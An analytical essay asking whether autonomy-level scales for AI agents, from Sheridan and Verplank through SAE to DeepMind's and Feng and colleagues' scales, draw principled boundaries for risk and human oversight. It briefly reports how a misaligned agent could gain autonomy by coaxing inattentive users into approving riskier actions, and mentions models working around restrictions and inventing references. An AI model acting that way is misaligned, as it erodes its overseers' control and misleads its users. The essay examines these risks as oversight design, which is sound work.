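# Whether autonomy levels for AI agents mark principled boundaries

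## What autonomy levels are, and what would make a boundary principled

Autonomy levels are numbered grades that describe how much an AI agent does without a person's involvement. At the lowest level of a typical scale, a person does the work and the software helps on request. At the highest, the software works alone, and the person can at most watch it or switch it off. Engineers have graded machines this way since the 1970s, first remotely operated undersea vehicles and later cars, and since 2023 several groups of AI researchers have drawn up scales for agents. Some of these groups want the grades to have practical consequences, such as stricter testing above a certain level. If a duty begins at level 4, it matters a good deal whether level 4 differs from level 3 in more than its number.

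### Agents, autonomy, capability and reach

An AI agent is software built on one or more AI models that takes actions in an environment, such as running code or sending messages, to reach a goal. This definition is broad, and no definition is generally accepted. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, compare definitions from two companies. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic stresses that the language model directs its own process and tool use. Both definitions require some independence, which makes it awkward to grade agents by how independent they are. Software that acts only when its user tells it to would hardly count as an agent, so the lowest level would be empty. Lassiter and Bent instead treat autonomy as one of five dimensions on which a system can be more or less agent-like. The others are interaction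 with an environment, learning, goal-directed behavior, and consistency over time.

Autonomy is how far an agent operates without its user's involvement. The user can be a human or another agent that calls on it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses nearly the same definition, but defines autonomy by how far the developer intended the agent to operate without its user. On this view, a developer can raise or lower an agent's autonomy without changing the underlying model.

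Capability is how well a system can perform tasks, regardless of what its owner allows it to do. Reach is what an agent's tools and permissions let it affect, and whether anyone can undo the effects. Feng and colleagues use "agency" for something close to reach. They define it as the capacity to intend an action and carry it out, and point out that an agent with few tools has little of it.

They illustrate the difference with a pair of agents. One can only call a calculator, but it runs in the background all day, working through large volumes of sums unsupervised. The other has many tools, say for browsing the web, filling in forms and paying for things, but it stops and asks its user before each step. The calculator agent has high autonomy but very little reach, and the reverse is true of the web agent. Most people would sooner leave the calculator agent alone overnight. Capability also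 varies separately. A much stronger model might make the calculator agent's sums more accurate, but the agent still couldn't buy anything unless the model found a way around its restrictions. That possibility is one reason the three properties are hard to keep apart in practice. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026), a scheme for organizations that build their own agents, also scores autonomy, system reach and reversibility separately, as three of its twelve dimensions.

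### From undersea robots to driverless cars

Discussions of autonomy levels usually start with Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of how people remotely control undersea vehicles and their manipulators. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) recount in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* that Sheridan and Verplank admitted they then had neither the devices nor the understanding to build a machine that could do such work entirely by itself. Levels were a way to get some of the benefits of autonomy without building a fully autonomous machine.

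Their scale has ten levels. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At levels 2 to 4 it offers a complete set of options, then a short list, then a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto and then goes ahead. At level 7 it acts and then reports what it did, at level 8 it reports only if the human asks, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human.

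Even in this short form, the steps differ in kind. If the human says nothing, the action doesn't happen at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. The step from level 2 to level 3 only narrows the options to "a few", and the condensed table gives no number, so Sheridan and Verplank could have added another level for cutting the options by half.

The short form also obscures the original's narrow scope. The 1978 table ran to three pages, and its title restricted it to "a single elemental decisive step", so each level described one decision rather than a whole machine or job. Johnson and colleagues complain that later researchers stretched the scale to cover entire systems and teams. Sheridan seems to have been surprised too, remarking years later that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected.

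*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) made the scheme more flexible by splitting what a system does into four functions (acquiring information, analyzing it, deciding, and acting) and allowing each its own level. A system could then gather and sort data by itself while a person made every decision. The paper described a continuum from low to high within each function. On this view, the numbered levels divide a continuum at points that could have been chosen differently.

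The scale that most influenced later writers on AI came from the car industry. SAE International, an association of engineers, first issued its levels of driving automation in January 2014. The current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), defines six levels.

| Level | SAE's name | What the system does | What is left to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
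| 0 | No Driving Automation | At most warns or intervenes for a moment | All the driving |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | Steers or controls speed, but not both | The rest of the driving, and watching the road |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | Steers and controls speed | Watching the road and supervising |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | Does all the driving under set conditions | Taking over on request |
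| 4 | High Driving Automation | Does all the driving under set conditions and copes with its own failures | No duty to take over |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | As level 4, wherever a human could drive | No duty to take over |

*SAE updates its levels of driving automation*, from Inside Autonomous Vehicles, explains that at level 3 the user must be ready to step in but may get at least a few seconds to prepare. From level 4 upward, the vehicle never needs the user to step in. Waymo's driverless cars, discussed in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (Božović, 2026), are the familiar example of level 4.

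SAE attaches a level to whichever feature is running, so one car can be at level 2 on the motorway and level 0 in town. The roles in the table are set by the design rather than by what people actually do, so a driver who ignores the road while level 1 cruise control is running still has the role of driver. This makes levels easier to assign, since an assessor can work from the design, but the level alone is not much evidence of how safely the person and the car are driving together.

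Researchers dispute whether the line between SAE levels 2 and 3 works as intended. A successor to the international version of the standard, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, has been in preparation since August 2023. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) covers how the taxonomy evolved and what its critics say. The 2021 text of the international version also lists "autonomous" as a deprecated term, but the people who borrowed the levels for AI did not follow this advice.

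AI researchers openly borrowed the idea of levels from SAE's scale for driving automation. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI system as capable as a human at most tasks), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) argue for levels in AI partly because SAE's levels allowed clear discussions of policy and progress. They sort uses of AI into six autonomy levels by the AI's role, from no AI at all to AI as an independent agent. Feng and colleagues sort agents into five levels by the user's role, from operator to observer, and propose that third parties certify the highest level at which an agent may run. Mitchell and colleagues use their own scale to support the conclusion that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, which Liu and colleagues cite. "Fully autonomous" names the top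 of each scale but means something different in each.

### An order without distances

The numbers on all these scales only rank the levels. Level 4 does not mean twice as much autonomy as level 2, and the step from 1 to 2 need not be the same size as the step from 4 to 5. Feng and colleagues could renumber their levels 1, 2, 3, 10 and 50 without changing the definitions. An average level of 3.4 for a company's agents is therefore meaningless, and a chart that shows risk rising in a straight line from level 1 to level 5 does so because the levels are numbered at equal intervals.

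An ordering lets one group adjacent levels. Liu and colleagues adopt Feng and colleagues' five levels and map levels 1 and 2 to low risk, levels 3 and 4 to medium, and level 5 to high. Only the boundaries between levels 2 and 3 and between levels 4 and 5 then separate risk tiers. This grouping may be right, but one cannot tell from the numbering.

Johnson and colleagues doubt that the 1978 scale even ranks systems in order of autonomy. A computer that only gathers options may well have more influence over the outcome than one that selects among them, even though it looks less autonomous, if it can filter the options and the human has no other way to learn what they were. They also note that a machine at level 6 of 10 looks semi-autonomous by its number, fully autonomous if judged by whether it can do all the work itself, and not autonomous at all if judged by who directs it. The filtering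 example is a good objection to levels 2 to 4. It has less force from level 5 upward, where each step takes away something the human had at the step before: first the need for approval, then the veto, then the automatic report.

### Sharp boundaries and principled boundaries

At level 6, a human who has ten minutes to object has a real veto. Shortening the window by a hundredth of a second leaves the veto real, since no human could notice the difference. But 60,000 such cuts reduce the window to zero, which leaves no veto. This is the sorites puzzle, which ancient Greek philosophers posed about a heap of sand that loses one grain at a time (*soros* is Greek for heap). The argument has two premises: a window of 60,000 hundredths of a second gives a real veto, and if a window of *n* hundredths does, so does a window of *n* − 1. Both look true, but together they imply that a window of zero gives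 a real veto, which is false. Words that generate the puzzle are vague, meaning that they have clear cases at both ends and doubtful cases in between, with no obvious dividing line. Philosophers disagree about where the argument goes wrong. Some hold that there is an exact cut-off which nobody can know, others that the statement "the veto is real" gradually becomes less true as the window shrinks. On either view ten minutes and zero are different, so the lack of an obvious dividing line does not show that there is no difference between them.

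A boundary is *sharp* if it leaves no doubtful cases, and vague if it leaves some. It is *principled* if it lies where something that matters for risk or oversight changes markedly or in kind. It is *conventional* if someone could just as well have drawn it nearby, however useful it becomes once people agree on it. People often confuse being sharp with being principled, but it is easy to find examples outside AI of boundaries with both properties, either one alone, or neither.

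Whether a boundary is sharp is a separate question from whether it is principled. A speed limit of 50 km/h is sharp but conventional. A camera can tell 50 from 51, but nothing changes abruptly for a car or a pedestrian at that speed, and a limit of 55 would have worked in much the same way. The distinction between childhood and adulthood is principled but not sharp. Children and adults differ in judgment and strength, among other things, but the change is gradual and happens on no particular birthday, although lawmakers choose one. Dropping a letter into a postbox crosses a line that is both sharp and principled, because the sender can no longer tear the letter up. The line between a hill and a mountain is neither, since nobody can say exactly where it falls and it would matter little if they could.

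Whether a boundary is sharp is a separate question from whether it marks a real difference. The levels are not necessarily arbitrary just because nobody can say exactly where level 3 ends, since childhood has no exact end either and still differs from adulthood. A perfectly clear definition of level 4 also doesn't show that the level marks something real, because a speed limit is just as clear and its exact value is arbitrary.

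### Three tests for a boundary

We can judge whether a boundary on an autonomy scale is principled only if we know what is supposed to change there. The two main candidates are expected harm and human control. Another test is whether anyone can use the boundary.

A boundary passes the **risk test** if expected harm changes markedly there, other things being equal. Expected harm is the sum, over the possible bad outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its severity: *H* = Σ *pᵢhᵢ*. Other things are equal when we compare two versions of the same agent, one on each side of the boundary, with the same capability and reach in the same environment. Feng and colleagues provide such a setting by describing one example agent at all five levels while keeping its model, tools, environment and request fixed. To pass, *H* must jump at the boundary, or at least rise much faster there than within the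 levels on either side. If *H* climbs evenly up the scale, no boundary passes, even though the top level is more dangerous than the bottom one, because moving any boundary a little would make no difference.

A boundary passes the **oversight test** if a form of human control or responsibility exists on one side and not on the other. Reviewing an agent's plan every ten minutes instead of every hour gives a user more control, but the form of control is the same, so this difference doesn't pass the test. A user who can approve single actions does have a form of control that is missing for a user who can only switch the whole agent off.

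A boundary passes the **application test** if two competent, independent assessors with the same evidence agree on which side of it a given system falls, regardless of who paid for the assessment. They might work from the system's design, as SAE's definitions suggest, or from watching it run.

Only the risk and oversight tests bear on whether a boundary is principled. A boundary that passes only the application test is a well-made convention. For example, a level could be defined by whether an agent checks with its user at least once every ten actions. Assessors would agree on the count, but an agent that checks in every ten actions doesn't differ in any important way from one that checks in every eleven. Conversely, the difference between users who think about what they approve and users who click "yes" out of habit may matter a great deal for harm and control, but an assessor who sees only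 the clicks may be unable to tell them apart.

The risk and oversight tests can also disagree. If the veto window at level 6 shrinks from a minute to a tenth of a second, expected harm may rise steeply at the point where people can no longer react in time, even though they formally keep the veto. Conversely, if the calculator agent's user loses the power to approve or reject its actions and can only watch it and switch it off, the boundary passes the oversight test because a form of control has disappeared. But expected harm barely changes, since the worst the agent can produce is a wrong sum. Liu and colleagues' rules put every level 5 agent in the high-risk tier, so this calculator would be in the same tier as an unsupervised agent that can move money.

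## Google DeepMind's levels: the role the AI plays

Morris and colleagues hold that risk depends on both what an AI system can do and how people work with it, so an assessor can learn little about risk from an autonomy level alone. An unsupervised calculator, for example, has a lot of autonomy but does little harm. Morris and colleagues first posted their paper in 2023, presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024 and revised it in September 2025. Most of it is about capability, especially how to tell how far a system is from AGI. The autonomy levels take up one table and a few paragraphs near the end.

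According to Google DeepMind, earlier scales measured how much control a designer hands over to the computer. Its own levels describe how a person and an AI share the work.

| Level | AI's role | Who does what | Example uses | Capability that likely unlocks it | Example risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | Human does everything | Sketching in pencil, typing in a text editor | None | Those that exist already |
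| 1 | Tool | Human "fully controls" the task, AI automates "mundane sub-tasks" | Search engine, grammar checker | Competent narrow AI | De-skilling, disruption of industries |
| 2 | Consultant | AI has a "substantive role", but only when a human invokes it | Summarizing documents, generating code, choosing most of one's entertainment | Expert narrow AI, emerging AGI | Over-trust, radicalization, targeted manipulation |
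| 3 | Collaborator | "Co-equal" partners coordinate goals and tasks | Training with a chess program, socializing with AI characters | Expert narrow AI, competent AGI | Treating AI as a person, rapid societal change |
| 4 | Expert | AI "drives interaction", human gives guidance and feedback or does subtasks | Scientific discovery, such as protein folding | Expert AGI | "Societal-scale ennui", mass labor displacement, decline of human exceptionalism |
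| 5 | Agent | "Fully autonomous AI" | Autonomous personal assistants | Exceptional AGI, superintelligence | Misalignment, concentration of power |

"Agent" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary usage. A program that books flights but asks before paying is an AI agent in the usual sense, but it isn't at level 5.

### What capability unlocks

The fifth column uses the paper's separate capability scale. Narrow AI does a clearly limited set of tasks, while general AI handles a wide range of non-physical ones, including learning new skills. Either kind is "emerging" if it roughly matches an unskilled human or does somewhat better, "competent" if it reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "expert" at the 90th, "exceptional" at the 99th, and "superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. Skilled adults are those who have the relevant skill, so only people fluent in English count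 when the task is writing English. A general system gets the rating it reaches on most tasks.

A capability level unlocks an autonomy level if it makes it possible, or likely, that people will successfully deploy and adopt that way of working. Morris and colleagues' central claim is that growing capabilities "unlock new interaction paradigms, but do not determine them". They illustrate this with cars. Even once cars can drive themselves everywhere, people will still have reasons to drive manually, such as teaching a learner, holding a driving test, having fun or coping with failed sensors. Likewise, a company could build an AGI and offer it only as a consultant.

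Suppose each autonomy level *a* needs some minimum capability *m*(*a*) to work well. A system of capability *c* can then run at any level for which *m*(*a*) ≤ *c*, and people choose among those levels. Risk depends on both capability and autonomy level, *R*(*c*, *a*), so the same autonomy level can be harmless with one system and dangerous with another. This simplifies a little, because capability on DeepMind's scale has two dimensions. An expert narrow system can fill the consultant role, but so can an emerging general one, because a general system is usually uneven and will be better than "emerging" at some tasks.

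This is a good argument against judging an AI system by its model alone. If a model is too risky to run unattended, its developer can still release it in one of several more supervised roles instead of shelving it. But "unlocking" a role only means that a system has the capability needed to succeed in it. Someone could still let a weak system run unattended, and the table doesn't cover the accidents that would follow.

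### Which capability cut-offs are conventional

The 90th and 99th percentiles are conventional cutoffs. Nothing in particular happens when a system passes from the 89th percentile to the 90th, and 85 and 95 would have worked as well. The 50th percentile is slightly more principled, because a system above it does better than most of the people who might otherwise do the task. "Superhuman" marks a real end point, since no person does better than a system at that level.

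Even these two depend on the comparison group. A mediocre chess program might beat the median adult but lose to the median adult who plays chess. Other researchers have chosen different groups. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose comparing systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use a well-educated adult. At the top end, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, reserve "superintelligence" for systems that outperform large groups of experts, which is much harder than outperforming any one person. They add that intelligence is a continuum, so the thresholds needn't be precise.

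Besides the choice of people, "better than the average human" leaves open which tasks count and under what conditions people attempt them, as Aguilera Briones (2026) points out in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*. Morris and colleagues decline to say what share of tasks a general system must pass, though they expect it to be very high, but probably below 100%.

The unlocking column is therefore a set of rough forecasts, and Morris and colleagues call its entries predictions. This doesn't make the autonomy boundaries conventional too, because the definition of level 4 refers to who drives the interaction and would stay the same if "expert" began at the 85th percentile.

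### The five boundaries

Levels 0 and 1 differ in whether the person uses AI at all, which depends on what counts as AI. Morris and colleagues class calculators and compilers as non-AI but simple rule-based systems as emerging narrow AI, so a spell-checker that looks words up in a list could be classed as either. The person still fully controls the task at level 1.

The step from tool to consultant depends on whether the AI's role is substantive. Fixing a comma is mundane and drafting a report is substantive, but many tasks fall in between. Successive versions of a grammar checker might fix commas, then reword sentences, then rewrite paragraphs. The checker's role becomes substantive at some point, but the writer oversees every version the same way, by reading each suggestion and accepting or rejecting it. This boundary looks the most conventional of the five.

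An AI that moves from consultant to collaborator no longer acts only when a human invokes it and becomes an equal partner. The definition doesn't specify what the AI and the human are equal in. If they do equal shares of the work, the boundary is an arbitrary point on a continuum, 50% rather than, say, 40%. If they have an equal say over goals, as the phrase about coordinating goals suggests, the boundary is more principled, because a user who has to negotiate goals has lost a form of control that a consultant's user keeps. The chess example fits neither reading well, because the program may be far stronger than the player, while the player alone decides what to practice.

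The collaborator and expert levels differ in who drives the interaction. This is clear enough when an AI plans a project and assigns subtasks to people, but in many working sessions the lead changes every few minutes. People can also be wrong about their own role. Lassiter and Bent describe research by Shome and colleagues in which users of agents were uncertain about their role, and some misunderstood when they had to take over.

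The example at level 4 is also puzzling. If "protein-folding" refers to a program like AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, then the program fits the definition of a consultant. Its answers may be superhuman, but a scientist still invokes it and decides what to do next.

The last boundary separates level 4, where a person still guides the work or does part of it, from level 5, where the AI can work without either kind of input. Taken at face value, this boundary passes the oversight test, because level 5 removes the person's ability to steer the work as it proceeds.

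These five conditions don't measure one underlying quantity, so they can point to different levels for the same piece of work. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug and goes to lunch. The agent acts only when a human invokes it, which fits level 2, but it chooses every step, which fits level 4, and runs without human input, which fits level 5. Morris and colleagues allow a system's autonomy level to vary with circumstances, but that doesn't resolve a conflict within a single circumstance. They also cite the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's view that high automation can coexist with high human control and call it compatible with their approach, but a single scale from "human does everything" to "fully autonomous" has no obvious place for a system that is high on both.

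### Whether the order is an order of danger

The risk column lists kinds of harm but not how much of each to expect, and a higher level doesn't necessarily mean worse harm. Radicalization, which can end in killings, appears at level 2, while societal-scale ennui, a sort of mass listlessness, appears at level 4.

Morris and colleagues can fairly reply that they never offered such a ranking. The heading refers only to examples of the risks each level introduces, and risks can accumulate. A society that uses AI as an expert would presumably still have recommender systems, along with whatever radicalization they cause. But a longer list of risks needn't mean more expected harm, since some of the earlier risks may become less likely. For example, according to the paper, expert AGI would probably reduce the risk of AI carrying out tasks incorrectly.

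A deeper problem with using the column as evidence about autonomy is that capability also generally rises from one row to the next. Mass labor displacement appears beside expert AGI, and one can't tell whether people would lose their jobs because AI drives the interaction or because it outperforms nine in ten skilled workers. In a later DeepMind paper, *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) link displacement to capability. They hypothesize that "jagged" systems, strong at some tasks and weak at others, will tend to complement human workers, while systems with more even abilities may replace workers wholesale once they are cheap enough.

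The table therefore can't show that any boundary passes the risk test. That test needs a comparison at equal capability, like the one Feng and colleagues set up with their example agent.

### Fully autonomous, aligned and ready to ask

The table defines level 5 briefly, but the text adds conditions. A level 5 system can act "in an aligned fashion without continuous human oversight" and recognize when to consult humans. "Aligned" roughly means that it does what people want. Yet the table lists misalignment as the first risk of level 5. If the definition requires alignment, a misaligned system can't be level 5, and one that runs by itself doesn't fit any level.

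The best reply is that the text describes an ability rather than a guarantee. A licensed driver can drive safely but may still crash. Similarly, a system that can act in an aligned way could be allowed to work alone on that basis and later fail to act that way.

Consulting a human also doesn't have to move a system back to level 4. At level 4 the human takes part throughout, whereas at level 5 the system decides when it needs a human. On this reading, the boundary depends on who decides when a person enters the work, which is a real difference in control and similar to the one behind level 9 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. This reading makes level 5 more coherent but harder to apply. An assessor can see from the design whether a system can ask for help, but has to watch it work to learn whether it asks at the right times.

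### "Not yet unlocked"

Morris and colleagues tie level 5 to exceptional AGI or superintelligence, and label its only example, autonomous personal assistants, "not yet unlocked". The September 2025 revision keeps this label, although the 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of agent products, records that companies were selling agents that run without human involvement that year.

These systems were far from exceptional AGI. Genewein and colleagues, also mostly at DeepMind, describe the models of 2026 as superhuman in many respects but still not general enough for AGI, by which they mean only the "competent" level. Yet they list among these models' achievements a run that autonomously found and validated nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted patches for them.

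One reply is that the column gives likely unlocking levels, not strict minimums. Morris and colleagues also expect uneven systems to unlock more autonomy for the tasks they are best at, and finding software flaws may be such a task. This reply is reasonable, but the level 5 row doesn't convey it. For levels 1 to 4, the table names a system with which the level is already possible, usually one weaker than the likely unlocking level, but for level 5 it names none. Morris and colleagues are more permissive when they discuss driving. They expect a car that can drive itself anywhere to be narrow AI, which looks like full autonomy without AGI.

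A stronger reply is that the text requires more for level 5 than running unattended, since the system must also know when to consult a human. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents that send email, manage files and run commands on their own, concludes that these agents lacked the self-knowledge to recognize reliably when a task was beyond them or when to defer to their owner. If that is typical, level 5 was still locked and the label was right.

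But then it is unclear where those agents belong. Level 4 fits badly if nobody guides them as they work, and they lack the judgment for level 5. The table has no row for unattended agents with poor judgment, which an assessor would especially want to place. A six-level scale by Mirsky (2025) does have a place for them. *Agents of Chaos* puts its agents at level 2 of that scale, where an agent reaches level 3 only if it can recognize the limits of its competence and hand control to a human. Mirsky thus uses this ability to mark a boundary in the middle of the scale, while Morris and colleagues build it into the top level. They say that levels 3 and 4 may also work well only if the AI knows when to ask for help, but they don't include this in the definitions of those levels.

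### What DeepMind has changed since

DeepMind's papers from 2025 and 2026 leave the autonomy levels essentially as they were. *Levels of AGI*, a short summary from January 2024 (Morris, 2024), defines the six levels in almost the same words as the September 2025 revision. The revision renames the "Virtuoso" capability level "Exceptional", following *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), but keeps the cut-off at the 99th percentile. In their 2023 abstract, Morris and colleagues hoped the framework would be useful in the way that levels of autonomous driving are, but the 2024 conference abstract omits that sentence.

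The follow-ups develop the framework's treatment of capability. Burnell and colleagues propose measuring ten mental faculties, such as memory and reasoning, and do not grade autonomy. Morris, Altman and colleagues now treat a system's AGI level as a floor above which particular abilities can spike. They leave open whether a merely competent AGI with spikes in the wrong abilities could bring risks that the original framework expected only at higher levels. If so, the 2023 table's pairing of capabilities with risks would need revising, even if the six roles stayed the same.

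*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats handing a task to an AI as a sequence of decisions, which can involve transferring authority, responsibility and accountability. A manager might let an AI choose every step of a project while remaining answerable for the result. The label "Expert" would show who drives the work but not who is answerable for the result.

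## Levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer

Feng and colleagues grade an agent by its user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Knowing the AI's role doesn't settle what the person working with it can still do. DeepMind's scale also uses "collaborator" and "consultant", but to describe the AI. A consultant on that scale is an AI that helps when a human asks, whereas for Feng and colleagues it is a user whom the agent consults.

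### Autonomy as a design decision

The central claim is that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability and its environment. A developer can make a very capable agent ask for approval before every action, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple, well-defined task.

Current products support this. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users can switch between "permission modes" mid-session by pressing two keys. In Manual mode, the agent asks before most edits and commands. In plan mode, it explores the code and proposes changes without making them. In auto mode, a second AI model checks the agent's actions so the user doesn't have to, and the software prompts the agent to continue without asking clarifying questions. The same model can do the work in all three modes. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) draws a similar distinction for organizations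 that deploy agents: an agent's capabilities inform the level an organization allows but do not determine it.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers some statistical evidence against the view that autonomy simply follows capability. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of work in Claude Code (those at the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth, whereas one would expect a jump with each new model if autonomy depended on capability alone. Other things also changed over those months, including the product and the tasks people gave it, so the figures don't show how much of the growth was a matter of choice.

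Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, adopt the five levels but object to treating autonomy as independent of capability and environment. The more an agent works alone, the fewer of its mistakes a person can correct, so its owner has to limit its reach to what the model can handle reliably. A task that needs an approver when the model is weaker may need only an observer when it is stronger. This is a good reason to consider the model when choosing a level. But the objection concerns which combinations of level, model and reach are sensible, while Feng and colleagues accept that capability and environment influence autonomy and claim only that developers have a choice.

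A harder problem for the claim is that some levels require a specific capability. Software can force an agent to stop before every action or remove the channel through which a user would send instructions, but no setting can make an agent ask good questions. At level 3, the agent has to work out what its user knows and when to ask, so if a developer picks that level for a weak model, the agent may never consult the user usefully. Developers therefore have the most choice at the two ends of the scale.

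The scale also doesn't specify who may change an agent's level, or when. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes that an agent hold a separate level for each skill, move up only with evidence of competence and a human's recorded permission, and drop back automatically if the quality of its work falls. Feng and colleagues warn that a misaligned agent could gain autonomy by gradually getting an inattentive user to approve riskier actions, and such rules would help reduce that danger.

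### One research agent, five designs

The example agent can operate a computer through its screen about as well as OpenAI's best system of early 2025. It can browse the web, run code and write documents, and it shares an ordinary computer with its user. The user wants help working out how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

At level 1 the user is an operator, who breaks the request into parts and does the research. The agent suggests search terms when the user opens a search engine, summarizes a report when the user clicks a button, and looks up literature on a concept the user highlights. When the user starts plotting data, the agent offers to complete lines of code. It can volunteer ideas but doesn't act on them until the user approves.

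At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, which the user edits directly. The agent reads and summarizes reports while the user forms hypotheses and analyzes datasets. Both add findings to a shared document. When the agent hits a paywall, it tells the user, who decides to skip the article. If the agent starts searching in circles or inventing references, the user can take over its part.

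At level 3 the user is a consultant. For example, an agent working on a research project plans the whole project, then revises the plan when the user asks to see the research questions before it starts the quantitative analysis. Later it asks the user which areas of the literature to explore and whether its references look reliable. The user can comment, pause the agent and ask it to redo a step, but can't take control of the work.

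At level 4 the user is an approver. Before the agent starts, the user can specify when it must ask for approval, such as whenever a login screen appears. The agent shows its plan for information only. It chooses datasets by itself and asks for an access key when an analysis tool needs one. Before writing the report, it proposes a casual document with bullet points, and it offers other formats if the user says no.

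At level 5 the user is an observer. The agent plans, reads, downloads data, runs its analysis, rewrites the report several times and delivers it. If something blocks it, it tries again or finds another way. The user can read the activity log or switch the agent off.

| Level | User's role | Controls the design must include | What the user loses on reaching this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Planning by the user; invocation or approval before the agent acts | Nothing, as this is the lowest level |
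| 2 | Collaborator | Handing control back and forth; a shared view of progress | Being the only one who plans and starts tasks |
| 3 | Consultant | Ways to give detailed feedback, beyond yes or no | Possibly the power to take over or edit the work directly |
| 4 | Approver | Approval requests for consequential actions; conditions the user can adjust | A say in the plan as the work proceeds |
| 5 | Observer | Emergency off-switch | All input, including approval |

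Users also approve consequential actions at levels below 4. Agents at those levels turn to their users when they are stuck or need a signature, but they seek other kinds of involvement as well. At level 4 only the requests for help and approval remain, and at level 5 these disappear too.

### Differences in kind and differences in contact

The boundary between operator and collaborator depends mostly on how much the user hands over at a time. Level 1 agents work on command, but commands vary in size. Completing a line of code is a small job, searching the literature on a concept takes several steps, and reading a stack of reports takes many more. The example puts the literature search at level 1 and the reports at level 2. Feng and colleagues list the line between short-term and long-term planning as an open question. In the example, the level 1 agent searches the web and returns with results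 after a single highlight, which doesn't fit a strict reading of "approval before actions" in which the user approves every click. On that reading, level 2 would remove a real veto.

A consultant communicates with the agent in more detail than an approver does. The level 3 agent asks what the user wants from the report, while the level 4 agent proposes a format and asks for a yes or no. A user who can keep rejecting proposals and then choose among alternatives can still steer the agent, though more slowly. Feng and colleagues could have added a level between these two, for an agent that offers three plans and lets its user pick one. *Separating Capability from Permission* accepts that organizations may want different numbers of levels.

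There is a decent argument that this boundary matters more than that, because a plan can be bad even if every step in it looks harmless. Suppose the research agent relies entirely on AI companies' own estimates of their economic impact. No single download would need approval, but a consultant might spot the problem in the plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to approve single actions. Most of those actions are probably routine, so the gap doesn't show that reviewing plans catches more mistakes. An approver can also recover some of the lost influence by writing "use government statistics" into the original request. It is hard to say whether the boundary is principled, but level 4 as described mainly reduces how much the user can say and how often.

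A user who moves from collaborator to consultant can lose the ability to step in directly, and more contact with the agent wouldn't replace it. A collaborator who sees the agent inventing references can do the search by hand. A consultant has to tell the agent to stop inventing them, which works only if the agent understands and complies. The result is usually the same, but it differs when the agent itself is faulty, because the consultant has to rely on that agent to carry out the corrections.

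This boundary could be firmer, because Feng and colleagues write only that there "may be no mechanism" for taking control at level 3. An agent that mostly consults its user but allows a takeover could fit either level. In the example, the user and the agent also share a computer, so a consultant could presumably pause the agent and finish the document by hand. The user would lose control more completely if the agent worked on a remote machine that the user couldn't reach.

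A user who moves from approver to observer can no longer change the work except by ending it. An approver who dislikes one payment can refuse it and let the rest of the job continue, but an observer has to let the payment through or shut everything down. When the user doesn't respond, a consequential action waits if the user is an approver and goes ahead if the user is an observer. Sheridan and Verplank's scale has the same reversal between levels 5 and 6. Requests for approval might become so rare that the user hardly feels like an approver, but the agent still can't proceed alone past any point that requires approval.

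Some products were already close to level 5 by the end of 2025. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined public information on 30 agents for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They found that two browser agents, Perplexity's Comet and one from Browser Use, gave users no way to be involved once a task had started.

People who borrow the scale keep changing what an observer can do. Feng and colleagues give the observer an off-switch, while Liu and colleagues mention only the ability to monitor. Safin and Balta's observer monitors and "can intervene". Level 5 was set apart by the user's lack of input, and an observer who can intervene has some input again. Some agents may lack even an off-switch. Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop four of the 30 agents, although these four run autonomously. The argument that level 5 differs in kind applies only to an observer who can't intervene.

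The scale also ties how much users can do to how much the agent asks of them, but users can let an agent run without approval and still interrupt it. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for newer users. The experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Someone who approves nothing but can correct the agent at any moment has less control than an approver in one way and more in another. None of the five levels describes this user well. They can step in as a consultant can, but the agent doesn't ask for their input.

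### Which actions are consequential

Level 4 depends on the agent asking the user before it takes consequential actions. Feng and colleagues don't define "consequential", and they acknowledge that an agent may find it hard to recognize such actions. An agent that treated nothing as consequential would behave like a level 5 agent until it got stuck. Their example shows how easily this judgment can go wrong, because the level 4 research agent asks whether the user wants bullet points but chooses the datasets itself, even though they matter far more to the report's conclusions.

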